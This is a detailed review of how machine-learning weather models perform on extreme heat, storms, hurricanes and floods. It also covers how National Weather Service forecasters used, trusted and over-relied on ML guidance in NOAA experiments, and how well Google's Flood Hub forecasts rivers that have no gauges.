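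### AI ensembles on record heat

Developers can avoid the averaging problem by training a network to produce many plausible forecasts. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two such AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They tested forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also corrected the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical method fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

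The first column of results uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not).

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Share of records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | Baseline | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
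| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

When a record is hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, the ensemble has given no warning of its full severity. The statistical correction removed most of these cases, so a service that already runs the physics-based ensemble can fix much of this weakness cheaply, although the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities.

The study covers one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble. Temperature also suits such a test because it varies smoothly and large samples are available. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record, because these events may be too rare for the same kind of statistical test.

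Van Velthoven and colleagues also examined cold and wind records. They compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble, again in 2022, using a score that covers both the probability of a record and its size.

| Record type | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | All four AI ensembles better, by 18–34% | All four better, by 2–10% |
| Cold | All four better, by 34–41% | All four better, by 9–17% |
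| Wind | Three better, by 16–19%; one 29% worse | The same three better, the fourth still worse |

GenCast-mini, a lightweight version of GenCast, was the ensemble that did worse on wind. Two of the other three ensembles also lost their advantage at ten days for wind records broken by a very wide margin.

A model's score can improve without its forecasts of extreme events getting better. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases without a record, in which it gave less probability to records that never happened. Its error on actual records hardly changed. The improvement is still useful to an official who wants fewer needless alerts, but it would not have given people better notice of the hottest days. The other three ensembles improved both in cases with records and in cases without them.

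### Disagreement about which records occurred

These comparisons depend on which dataset researchers treat as the truth. ERA5, which most developers use for training, is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with an older version of ECMWF's physics-based model. ECMWF's operational analysis uses a newer version and a finer grid. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

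Against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities of record heat at midnight UTC, which is night over most of the world's land. Wessel and colleagues then used 5,778 weather stations as a more independent check. WeatherNext 2's Brier scores for records were again better than the physics-based ensemble's, this time by 10–19%, and WeatherGen's were better by 7–16%. But 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. The AI ensembles' share was only 9–21% when measured against the analysis, but station readings are closer to what a town experiences.

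Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020. Two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on temperature records when the researchers used ERA5 as the truth, but HRES had the smallest errors when they used ECMWF's analysis. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset, so Zhang's finding is most secure for wind.

AI ensembles now forecast record heat better than physics-based models do. Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, said in a KIT press release (2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events, which looks too strong as a claim about forecast quality for record heat. They are still indispensable in another sense, because most AI models, including those tested here, start from an analysis that a physics-based system produces.

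### Extreme Weather Bench

Extreme Weather Bench, McGovern and colleagues' test set, covers events from 2020 to 2024 and uses direct observations where they are available. The first results compare AI models, including AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, against the HRES baseline.

| Event type | Source of the truth | Main results for the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Heat waves | Weather stations | Performance varied by region |
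| Major freezes | Weather stations | All struggled to predict the lowest temperatures at longer lead times |
| Severe-storm days | Reports from the US, Canada and Australia | Better than HRES at outlining the affected area, but mostly no better at spotting it early |
| Atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain) | ERA5 | Better than HRES at outlining the area in almost all cases |
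| Tropical cyclones | International archive of storm tracks | Mixed results for the place and time of landfall |

One average is not enough to judge how well AI models forecast extreme heat. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, AIFS was the only AI model to beat HRES on the peak temperature at every lead time, but none of the AI models beat HRES on the warmest night.

McGovern and colleagues added "marginal" days to guard against the forecaster's dilemma. For temperature, these are periods of at least five days in which a large region stayed between the 16th and 84th percentiles of its usual range. For storms, they are days in the United States and Canada with no tornado reports and fewer than ten hail reports. They did not choose days without any reports, because reports come in nearly every day from March to September and a completely quiet day would be too easy a test.

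All the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on the marginal temperature days, but they generally predicted too much risk on the marginal storm days. An emergency manager who relied on the models would probably call in staff too often. The models cannot represent individual storms, so the benchmark identifies areas where the air is unstable and the wind changes strongly with height. These conditions favour severe storms but do not always produce them.

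The marginal days are an imperfect check. The temperature set covers fairly ordinary weather, so it can't be used to test whether a model forecasts record heat in a week that is merely hot. The storm set excludes wind reports, so a day of widespread wind damage could count as marginal, and some of the apparent over-prediction may be correct.

Storm reports also supply only two of the four cells in the two-by-two table of forecasts and outcomes. A report inside the predicted area is a hit, and a report outside it is a miss. To count false alarms and correct rejections, researchers need to know where no severe weather occurred, and a lack of reports does not establish that because some events, such as tornadoes, can go unreported.

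To get around this, McGovern and colleagues spread each tornado and hail report over the surrounding area to map where severe weather was likely. They then compare this area with the predicted one, which gives values for all four cells. But these values measure areas rather than individual storms, and the false alarm ratio depends on how widely the researchers spread each report and where they draw the boundary. Reporting is also much sparser in Australia, where two reports are enough for a day to count as severe. The counts can help rank models within one region, but comparing them between regions would be misleading.

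### Hurricane tracks and intensity

AI models are generally good at predicting where a hurricane will go. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast, GenCast, FuXi and Aurora generally had smaller track errors than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts or the official forecasts. Large-scale winds steer hurricanes, and a coarse global grid can represent those winds well.

A storm's intensity depends on a compact core, which the same grid blurs. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three AI models predicted the track as well as the American physics-based model but, unlike it, underestimated the winds near the surface. For Typhoon Bebinca, an AI model had a smaller track error than a regional physics-based model but predicted the intensity less well. Intensity rankings can also depend on the reference data. FuXi did worse than HRES when compared with the archive of observed storms, but such rankings can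 reverse against ERA5.

Extreme Weather Bench scores forecasts of 98 cyclones at landfall, when intensity matters most to people ashore. In the Western Hemisphere, the AI models mostly predicted central pressure better than HRES, though less so at longer lead times. In the Eastern Hemisphere, they all had larger wind errors than HRES. McGovern and colleagues also found that performance varied by storm. GraphCast's forecasts converged early to Hurricane Beryl's eventual track, but every AI model had trouble predicting Typhoon Yagi's early track.

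These results all come from storms in 2024 or earlier, so they do not show how AI models performed in the 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons. For the models tested, the evidence supports using AI track forecasts to decide which stretch of coast to prepare. Assessments that depend on wind speed, such as whether a shelter's roof will hold, need a physics-based forecast or a forecaster's judgement as well.

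### From a grid square to a town

Many global AI models use a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree, or about 28 km. Hunt and Kerrville, which the Guadalupe flooded hours apart in July 2025, could both lie in one grid square. If a storm drops 200 mm of rain on a 10 km by 10 km patch and none on the rest of the square, the average over the square is only about 26 mm. A forecast could therefore be right for the square and still fail to indicate a dangerous flood.

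Van Velthoven's and Biegert's comparisons of ensembles and corrected forecasts were even coarser, using grid squares of 1.5 degrees, roughly 165 km across at the equator. Their results can help emergency managers decide which region to worry about, but they do not measure local peaks or wind gusts.

For rain, too, a model with a low average error can give poor warnings. In one study of Bangladesh that Messori and colleagues review, GraphCast had the lowest average error for rainfall one to three days ahead, but for extreme rain it had a lower CSI and more false alarms than the physics-based models. In the 2021 flood in Henan, China, GraphCast predicted the location of the rain better than HRES but underestimated the total, so an official could have used it to decide where to send pumps but not how many to send.

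Finer grids help with some of this. A regional AI model with 6 km spacing captured extreme rain from atmospheric rivers better than both ECMWF's global model and the 31 km AI model it was developed from. In China, a neural network that refined FuXi's rainfall forecasts to 1 km did better than HRES, though every model still underestimated the heaviest rain. Over Norway, an AI model called Bris forecast strong winds better than ECMWF's global model, but did worse than a regional physics-based model on the strongest winds. During the windstorm Poly, Bris missed the highest winds near the storm's centre.

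A local flood warning needs both fine detail and probabilities, along with information about the river. A single 1 km forecast can show a violent storm over one valley, but it may be the wrong valley. An ensemble can show that several valleys are at risk, but a 28 km grid is too coarse to show how hard the rain will fall in any of them. Even this combination is not enough for tornadoes, because the global models typically produce output only every six hours.

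Hybrid systems, which combine AI with a physics-based model, look like the most practical improvement for now. Messori and colleagues found that these systems produced some of the largest and most consistent gains. In a test on the North China floods of July 2023, researchers ran a regional physics-based model inside a global forecast from Pangu-Weather. Up to 8.5 days ahead, it gave useful predictions of where more than 400 mm of rain would fall, compared with 3 days when the global forecast came from the American physics-based model. The gain is large, but it comes from a single flood that the researchers chose after it had happened.

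## What happened when forecasters worked with machine-learning guidance?

Most of the scores discussed so far are for models used without a forecaster. In a forecast office, a forecaster reads the output alongside radar, other models and incoming reports, and may follow, change or ignore it. In a 2022 NOAA experiment, forecasters who had machine-learning guidance drew better hourly outlooks than those without it. Forecast offices have also tried automated storm probabilities during real severe weather, and many forecasters found them helpful. There is still no good evidence that public warnings improved as a result.

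### The 2022 experiment

WoFS-ML-Severe uses forecasts from the Warn-on-Forecast System, NOAA's experimental physics-based ensemble, to estimate the chance that a particular storm will produce a tornado, large hail or damaging wind. Flora, Gallo and colleagues tested it on live weather over 25 weekdays in May and early June 2022 (*Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, 2024).

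Each day, participants worked in two groups, each with two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other people, such as researchers. Both groups had the full Warn-on-Forecast System, but only one was supposed to use the machine-learning guidance. Participants were randomly assigned and spent part of the week in each group. They mapped the probability of each hazard for two one-hour periods, from 4 to 6 p.m. Central time. The study's researchers then checked whether anyone had reported the hazard within 39 km of each point.

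The table shows the Weather Service forecasters' gains on a score that combines the detection rate and the false alarm ratio across all probability thresholds.

| Hazard | Reports in the forecast hours | Gain with the guidance | AUC with the guidance | Typical rating of the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging wind | 815 | 20–25% | 0.90 | Very useful |
| Large hail | Between 70 and 815 | 20–25% | 0.91 | Very useful |
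| Tornado | 70 | Over 50% | 0.83 | Somewhat useful |

The tornado gain is the least certain, although it is the largest in percentage terms. All the groups scored much lower on tornadoes than on the other hazards, so even a small improvement is a large percentage. Much of the evidence comes from four days with several tornadoes each. Flora and colleagues conclude that the guidance helped most with wind and least with tornadoes.

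Even the wind result may be partly an artefact of how wind is reported. People often report damaging wind when a gust weaker than 58 mph brings down a tree, and the program was trained on such reports. It may therefore have become better at predicting reports than at predicting gusts of 58 mph.

Forecasters who had the guidance drew a larger area than those without it on 3 May and a smaller one on 26 May. On 3 May, the guidance highlighted northwest Ohio, where the raw model showed only weak winds. The forecasters who had it drew a wind area nearly ten times as large as the other group's, and the reports supported the larger area. On 26 May, the forecasters without the guidance drew an area six times as large as the other group's, while one of the forecasters with it drew a small area that matched the reports well.

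The next day, participants rated the maps from 1 to 5. For all three hazards, they rated the Weather Service forecasters' maps significantly higher when the forecasters had used the guidance. Participants from outside the Weather Service who used the guidance did about as well as, or better than, the Weather Service forecasters did without it. However, the researchers averaged the outsiders' maps before scoring them, which tends to cancel individual errors.

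### Confidence, workload and the honour system

Forecasters who had the guidance made better maps but were not significantly more confident in them. Many said the guidance raised their confidence when it agreed with their expectations and lowered it when it didn't, and these effects could cancel out in an average. Adjusting confidence this way would be healthy, since a forecaster should become less sure when a good source disagrees.

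Participants who had the guidance reported viewing more Warn-on-Forecast products, often 11 or more, than those without it, who usually viewed ten or fewer. The researchers had expected the guidance to save work by condensing many model fields into a few probabilities, but an unexpected probability in Ohio, for example, gives a forecaster a reason to check other maps. Participants could click on a storm to see five of the program's inputs and how they compared with those of past severe storms. Some found this reassuring, but others barely used it or felt overloaded.

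The extra checking may have improved the maps by itself. The overview of both systems that began each session for the group with the guidance may also have helped. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the guidance from the effects of the checking and the overview. It also did not score the guidance alone, so it cannot show whether the forecasters improved on it.

Both groups used the same web page, and the control group was only on its honour not to look at the guidance. If some of them did look, that would probably have made the groups more alike and hidden some of the benefit. A more serious limit is that the participants had volunteered to try new tools and had no warnings to issue or phones to answer. Forecast offices also don't issue one-hour probability maps, so the improvement in these maps is only indirect evidence that the guidance would improve warnings.

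### How a probability becomes a moving plume

The other main evidence comes from NOAA's demonstration of Probabilistic Hazard Information, which Calhoun and colleagues ran with forecast offices in the southern, eastern and central United States. The software takes ProbSevere's probability of any severe weather and TORP's probability of a tornado and, in four steps, draws each as a plume, a set of coloured contours stretching ahead of the storm.

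1. It fits an ellipse to ProbSevere's outline of the storm. For a tornado, it draws a circle with a radius of 7.5 km around the rotation that TORP detected, because a tornado's path on the ground can differ from the position of the rotation on radar.
2. It estimates the storm's motion. A new storm borrows the motion of an established neighbour or, if there is none, gets an estimate from a physics-based model. Over the next few updates, the software switches to following the centre of the storm.
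3. It moves the shape forward one minute at a time, for an hour for severe weather and half an hour for tornadoes. The shape grows to allow for errors in speed and direction, while the probability falls to zero.
4. Where the shapes overlap, it keeps the highest probability and draws contours around the result.

TORP would clutter the map if the software drew every detection, so a series of filters comes first.

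| Problem | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| Poor data far from the radar | Beyond 160 km, removes probabilities of 60% or less |
| Echoes from the ground near the radar | Removes likely false detections within 30 km |
| Wind farms and other permanent clutter | Removes detections that match known locations |
| Rotation with little rain or hail around it | Requires a stronger radar echo in the first few detections |
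| Weak signals | Requires a probability of 30%, but keeps following a detection that has reached it before |
| Two radars seeing the same rotation | Keeps the detection with the higher probability and longer history |

These filters can also hide real tornadoes, such as one crossing a wind farm. After comments from forecasters, the developers loosened two filters that had originally removed everything beyond 160 km and every probability below 30%. Under the 30% cutoff, a plume could vanish when a storm's probability dipped briefly from 32% to 28%. The filters cannot fully remove side-lobe contamination, in which the radar picks up echoes from outside its main beam. This can produce high tornado probabilities in the wrong place.

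### Two years of verification

Calhoun and colleagues compared the plumes with storm reports from June 2023 to April 2025.

| | Severe weather | Tornadoes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions, one every two minutes | 2,125,033 | 282,436 |
| Separate storms or areas of rotation | 163,092 | 48,960 |
| Average predictions for each | 13 | 6 |
| Distance allowed between plume and report | 5 km | 10 km or slightly more |
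| Time allowed | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Probabilities with the best CSI | 30–60% | 50% and above |
| Calibration | Too low below 20%, increasingly too high at high values | Too high throughout |

Successive predictions for one storm are nearly the same, so the millions of predictions contain much less independent evidence than millions of unrelated predictions would. The sample is still large enough that the calibration errors are unlikely to be due to chance, though unreported events may explain part of them. The evaluation also left out slowdowns and outages, so the results only describe the system when it was running normally.

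The quality of the guidance varied with the type of storm. On the North Dakota night in June 2025, when many of the storms were isolated and rotating, the best CSI was 0.51 for severe weather and about 0.44 for tornadoes. When Hurricane Beryl crossed Texas and Louisiana in July 2024, the best CSI was 0.19 for severe weather and 0.35 for tornadoes. People may have reported fewer events during the hurricane, which would lower the scores. Even so, a national average may not apply to hurricanes on the Gulf Coast.

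### Faults that the detection scores missed

About 60% of forecasters' feedback concerned how the plumes performed in particular events. The next table shows what the negative comments were about.

| Subject of complaint | Severe weather | Tornadoes |
|---|---|---|
| Storm motion | 75% | 30% |
| Gaps in coverage, or detections that vanished or shifted | 10% | 35% |
| Probability | 10% | 20% |
| False or missed detections | – | 15% |
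| Other | 5% | – |

These shares of comments reflect what bothered users, not how often each fault occurred. For severe weather, the probability rarely bothered them. One forecaster in Kansas saw plumes pointing in exactly the opposite direction to the storms. New cells kept forming at the tail of the system, and the software kept losing them and identifying them again.

If a storm moves at 40 mph, even a 30-degree error in its plume's direction will put the plume about 10 miles off after half an hour, though the storm's current probability could still be accurate. None of the reported scores measured motion separately, so a developer looking only at the CSI would not have known that motion was the main complaint.

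In 2017, Karstens and colleagues asked six emergency managers to rank the parts of a forecast by importance. The managers ranked the forecaster's written discussion first and the storm's arrival time second, both ahead of the probability. The software calculates arrival time from the storm's motion, so the most common fault in the severe-weather plumes affected the arrival time.

The developers responded by switching from a model with a 13-km grid to one with a 3-km grid, and later by assigning new storms the motion of neighbouring ones. Early in the project, more than 70% of feedback was about performance, and the share then fell. The fixes probably caused much of the fall, though some forecasters may have tired of reporting the same fault. Gagne, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learned from Building Real-Time Machine Learning Testbeds for AI2ES*, also report that running systems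 live exposes problems that overall statistics hide.

### Why forecasters preferred probabilities that were too high

Forecasters overwhelmingly told Calhoun and colleagues that they would rather have probabilities that were too high than too low. They wanted to see every storm that might become dangerous and decide for themselves which ones to watch. This makes sense because checking a harmless storm takes perhaps a minute, and missing a tornado could lead to deaths. But one forecaster wanted the tornado probabilities only "a little hot", not so high that people would discard them.

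Unlike forecasters, most emergency managers cannot examine the storm's rotation and dismiss a bad percentage, and acting on one may mean calling in staff or stopping an event. If the tornado guidance gives 40% when the true chance is 20%, a hospital that should act at 30% would act too early. If this happened often, its staff would learn to ignore the guidance.

Forecasters did not always correct the probabilities before passing them on. Some used the plumes mainly as background for their own messages, but one described putting the values into a graphic about a storm that was not yet severe because the values "seemed reasonable". Offices also relayed trends in the probabilities to emergency managers in the chat room. The bias that forecasters like can therefore reach people who have no way to allow for it.

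The software could calibrate the inflated tornado probabilities and lower the threshold for showing storms to forecasters, say from 30% to 15%. Forecasters would still see the doubtful storms they want to see, and an emergency manager could take a 20% probability literally. In the severe-weather guidance, probabilities below 20% need to be raised instead, because those storms turned severe more often than the guidance predicted.

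### How forecasters come to trust guidance

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters, each about a prototype for either hail or storm type. At least half considered it essential to know how well the guidance's predictions have matched what happened and when it fails, and to be able to compare it with observations. They differed on how much they needed to know about how it works. One said, "I don't trust black boxes", while another would "latch on to it right away" if it performed well.

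Most of all, forecasters wanted to try the guidance themselves. They described learning which model does well in which situation, so that they could correct for its usual errors. A developer's verification statistics are a poor substitute, because they may come from another region or season. Forecasters don't have time to learn a model this way during a storm, so participants in the plume demonstration often asked to replay past events, and the developers began building an archive for them.

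The word "AI" seems to put few forecasters off. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combines those 16 interviews with 13 about coastal fog. Twelve of the forecasters learned only at the end that the product they had reviewed used machine learning. None of the 12 thought worse of it, and some said they would be more excited about such a product. Several forecasters worried that the technology would replace them, but none said they opposed its use. Any who did oppose it may have declined to be interviewed or kept quiet.

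A survey at the 2021 testbed supports this. In *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, Harrison, McGovern and colleagues found few differences between how participants judged machine learning and other guidance. Forecasters, researchers and academics differed more over what makes a new product succeed. Developers who choose the features and scores that matter to other developers may build something that forecasters have little use for.

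The Storm Prediction Center has gone further than most offices in adopting machine-learning models, which it now uses for tornadoes, wind, hail and wildfires. In *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance* (Harrison, Jirak and Marsh, 2026), the center's researchers say that several problems in developing the models and handing them over may have made forecasters slower to adopt them.

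### Guidance for two to six hours ahead

In *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance* (March 2026), Flora, Varga and colleagues describe two models for the hours between a watch and a warning, when emergency managers might open shelters or close schools. One uses gradient-boosted trees, the method behind ProbSevere, and the other is a neural network. Each gives the chance of any severe weather within 36 km over a period from two to six hours ahead. The researchers trained both models on 75 days of forecasts and tested them on another 33.

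Both programs did better than a carefully calibrated baseline, which used the rotation of storms in the physics-based model. But their best CSI was about the same as the baseline's, because all three highlighted similar areas. The improvement came mainly at higher probabilities, between 40% and 60%. The programs also repeated the physics-based model's errors in storm position.

| | Baseline | Boosted trees | Neural network |
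|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability it gives | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| Calibration | Good | Best of the three | Too high between 30% and 80% |

A school district that closes only when the forecast probability reaches 70% would never close based on the boosted trees' forecasts, although the boosted trees had the best overall scores. The neural network's forecasts could lead the district to close, but they would overstate the risk at around that level. The researchers leave open whether the neural network's more confident forecasts would be more useful to forecasters.

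The guidance suits a decision about a county better than one about a single school, because in earlier work, models trained to predict severe weather within 9 or 18 km had little or no skill. All the data came from the warm season, mostly in the Great Plains. The boosted-tree version already runs in near-operational form on the Warn-on-Forecast website, but the researchers say they still need feedback from users.

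### Signs of over-reliance

Forecasters can also trust guidance too much. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes trust, a state of mind, from reliance, a behavior. People can rely on a system they don't fully trust because it saves time or reduces their workload. For example, a tired forecaster might accept an automated storm outline without much faith in it.

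In the older testbed trials, which provide the best record of such choices, forecasters could accept or change each part of an automated forecast. In 2016, according to Karstens and colleagues, they left the software in control of the storm's outline in over 80% of forecasts but kept its probabilities only about 5% of the time. In 2017, after the software began to predict how the probability would change instead of assuming a steady decline, forecasters kept the probabilities about 30% of the time. They changed the storm's speed or direction in 40–50% of cases in both years.

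Forecasters appear to have used the guidance selectively rather than trusting it blindly. The low figure for 2016 may partly reflect confusion, since *Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance* (Harrison, Karstens and McGovern, 2017) reports that forecasters in the early trials had difficulty understanding the guidance. Changing a probability also does not always improve it. In an earlier trial that Karstens and colleagues cite, automated forecasts were better calibrated than the forecasters' own and covered less area with false alarms, but did worse on other measures.

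Forecasters may rely too heavily on newer tools. In the 2022 experiment, Flora and colleagues thought that some participants might have trusted the guidance too much because they were keen to try it and didn't know its errors. One forecaster told Wirz and colleagues that they would probably assume a product was better if it used machine learning, but admitted that this was not the right way to think. Calhoun and colleagues note that forecasters' probabilities for the same storm differ much less now that the software suggests a starting value. Closer agreement is good if that value is right, but if it is wrong, forecasters will tend to make the same mistake.

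None of these studies measured how often wrong guidance led forecasters into errors they would otherwise have avoided. The 2022 experiment is slightly reassuring, because when the forecasters with the guidance did badly, those without it did badly too. Calhoun and colleagues warned of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but did not test for it.

### Did the warnings change?

Nearly 10% of forecasters in the demonstration described cases where the plumes helped with a difficult warning decision. In one, two storms were merging and their motion was hard to judge, so the office used the plume to decide which area to warn. In another, a forecaster was deciding whether to continue a severe thunderstorm warning when TORP began to show a signal. The forecaster looked at the rotation again, saw it tightening and issued a tornado warning.

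These accounts show how the guidance can help, but people are more likely to report a success than a plume that wasted their time. The demonstration had no comparison group, so it cannot show what the same offices would have done without the plumes.

The timing of warnings on the North Dakota night is just as hard to interpret. All times below are p.m. Central.

| Storm | Tornado probability | Tornado warning | Tornado reported |
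|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% at 7:22 | 7:38 | 7:41 |
| Second | 83% at 10:18 | 10:25 | 10:25 |
| Second, new area of rotation | 92% at about 10:36 | 10:44 | 10:44 |
| Third, farther south | 76% at 10:01 | 10:04 | 10:14 |

Two of the warnings came at the same time as the tornado reports, seven or eight minutes after the probability had passed 80%. A forecaster had good reason to wait for more evidence, because more than half of that night's alarms at the 80% threshold were false and side-lobe contamination made some of the later probabilities unreliable.

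*Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, a student research paper by Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues, retrospectively matched 1,722 of the 2,010 tornado warnings from 2018 with a TORP probability from around the time the forecaster issued each one. Forecasters did not have TORP that year. About 35% of the matched warnings had a tornado. Keeping only the warnings with a probability of at least 10% would have left that share unchanged, and a threshold of 20% would have raised it only slightly.

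At a 30% threshold, the office would have kept about 80% of the warnings that had a tornado, and about 40% of the warnings it kept would have been right. By a rough calculation, it would have cancelled 400 false alarms and 120 good warnings, or about three false alarms for each good warning lost. Cancelling warnings at random would give a ratio of about two to one, so TORP added some information. But when forecasters became stricter after 2011, they avoided about six false alarms for each additional tornado that went without advance warning.

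This was a hard test because it included only storms that a forecaster had already decided to warn on. TORP may be more useful for drawing attention to a storm that nobody is watching, and its later readings on the tested storms might also be better. Still, forecasters should be wary of using a low TORP probability as a reason not to warn.

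## Do these systems work where stations, staff and money are scarce?

The forecasters in the American experiments had dense radar coverage, decades of storm reports and colleagues in the same room. Many weather services have none of these. Machine learning appeals to them because a trained model costs little to run and can forecast floods on rivers without gauges. It probably helps with river floods, though the evidence comes from tests on past years, mostly on rivers with gauges. It helps much less in a district that has no money to act on a warning.

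### Observations, forecasters and the means to act

A warning can fail because nobody has the observations to make or check a forecast, because no forecaster is free to interpret it, or because the people who receive the warning cannot act on it. Machine learning mainly addresses the lack of observations. It may ease or worsen a shortage of forecasters, and it cannot provide money for relief.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, counts warning systems each year with the UN's disaster office. In the November 2026 count, 136 countries, or 70%, reported having a system for several hazards, according to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026). That was up from 119 in WMO's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025). Countries report this themselves, and a partial system counts. Only 64 countries could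 do all four parts of the job (know the risks, monitor and forecast hazards, send out warnings, and prepare a response), according to a draft of the new report described in Jessop, Aquino and Sharma's *Analysis-Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (2026).

Observations are especially sparse in Africa. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said some European countries have more weather stations that meet global standards than all of Africa.

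The gaps in who receives warnings and who can act on them are just as large. In a 2025 poll that Jessop and colleagues cite, 95% of East Asians who had been through a disaster in the previous five years had received a warning, compared with 47% in Central and Western Africa. Fewer than half of the people who got a warning in low- and lower-middle-income countries could act on it. If that holds for Central and Western Africa, fewer than one in four people who went through a disaster there got a warning they could use. Warning everyone would roughly double that share, but more than half would still be unable to act.

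Global Issues also reports that death rates from disasters are 6.1 times lower in countries with substantial or comprehensive warning systems. Warnings must account for some of the difference, but these countries also tend to have stronger houses and better hospitals, so the ratio overstates what a new warning system would achieve.

The shortages make each other worse, as when a lack of money reduces the data people can collect. In a poor suburb of Lima, more than 60 volunteers watch for floods and mudslides, and one of them measures rain on her roof with a homemade gauge and sends the readings by WhatsApp. She told Jessop and colleagues that people sometimes stop monitoring because they have to earn a living, and that even the phone bill can be hard to pay.

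AI forecasts are attractive here because they need little computing power to run. *AI weather forecasts up to 1,000 times more efficient* (Loughlin, 2026) gives the most optimistic figure. NOAA's AI ensemble saves less, using 9% of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart. A small service could run its own global forecasts with that much computing power, but it would still need a starting analysis from a large forecasting centre and someone on duty overnight to judge the output. WMO has warned against using AI forecasts unthinkingly, according to *‘Don’t switch your brain off’* (2026) from PINA, a Pacific news agency.

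### River forecasts without river gauges

Google's Flood Hub, a public website, is the largest attempt to forecast floods where measurements are missing. Hydrologists usually must tune a river model to a long record of measurements from that river. A neural network trained on thousands of rivers can instead learn how slope, soil and climate affect the way land responds to rain, and apply this to a river with no record.

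Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested an early version in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*. They divided river gauges at random into ten groups, trained the network on nine and tested it on the tenth, so the training data included no measurements from the test locations. Its forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were about as reliable as existing same-day estimates, or better. A random split is a fairly easy test, however, because a withheld gauge may have an upstream neighbour in the training data, which would not be available in a country with no gauges.

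Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, describe the version that now runs on Flood Hub. It works in four steps:

1. It takes 92 fixed facts about the land that drains into the river, such as slope, soil and forest cover.
2. It adds a year of daily weather from satellites, rain gauges and two forecast models, ECMWF's HRES and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. If one source is missing, it averages the rest.
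3. A network with a form of memory reads the days in order, which lets it keep track of things like melting snow.
4. It gives a range of possible values for the river's average flow on each day, up to seven days ahead.

Google's flood forecasts cover more than 240,000 locations in roughly 150 countries, according to its page *Which countries are covered by the forecasts?* Cohen's team tested the model on about 1,220 river basins, equal to about 0.5% of the number of locations covered. Google Research acknowledges in *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* that a lack of data for checking the model limits its expansion. Google shows unchecked forecasts in a separate layer meant for experts. This is sensible, but the places that most need a forecast are likely to be in that layer.

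### Six extra days, or one

The main result of the 2026 evaluation is that the new version extends reliable forecasts by six days on rivers with gauges and by one day on rivers without. Its forecasts that far ahead were not significantly worse than the old version's same-day estimates. Part of the larger gain on gauged rivers may come from rivers that had gauges in the new training data but not in the old.

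The next table shows the median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of forecasts seven days ahead. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than always predicting the river's average flow scores 0.

| | River's own gauge in the training data | No gauge |
|---|---|---|
| New version without GraphCast | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| New version with GraphCast | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The old version also scored 0.37 on rivers without gauges. Google had redesigned the network and, according to Google Research, increased the training data from 5,680 gauges to nearly 16,000, but neither change helped those rivers at this range. All of their improvement came from GraphCast's weather forecasts. A gauge on the river itself helped more, raising the score from 0.48 to 0.64, so the model is a poor reason to close gauges or not build them.

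A good score doesn't guarantee good flood warnings. The formula is:

Efficiency = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences between observed flows and their average)

Suppose a river carries 100 cubic metres of water a second for nine days and 600 on the tenth, and floods the town when the flow exceeds 500. A model that forecasts 100 on the first nine days and 400 on the tenth misses the only flood but still scores 1 − 40,000 / 225,000, or 0.82, about the same as the new version's median for same-day flow on gauged rivers (0.83). GraphCast makes this kind of error more likely because its forecasts, while improving the timing of rises and falls, made the predicted flow less variable, as one would expect from a network trained on squared error. Cohen and colleagues did not report detection rates or false alarm ratios, which an emergency manager would need.

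The model also predicts daily averages, which suit large rivers where floods take days to travel downstream but not rivers that rise within hours. In July 2025, the Guadalupe at Hunt rose from flood stage to more than 37 feet in little over two hours. Accuracy is also lower in dry regions, where rivers rise suddenly and the forecast depends almost entirely on accurate rainfall inputs.

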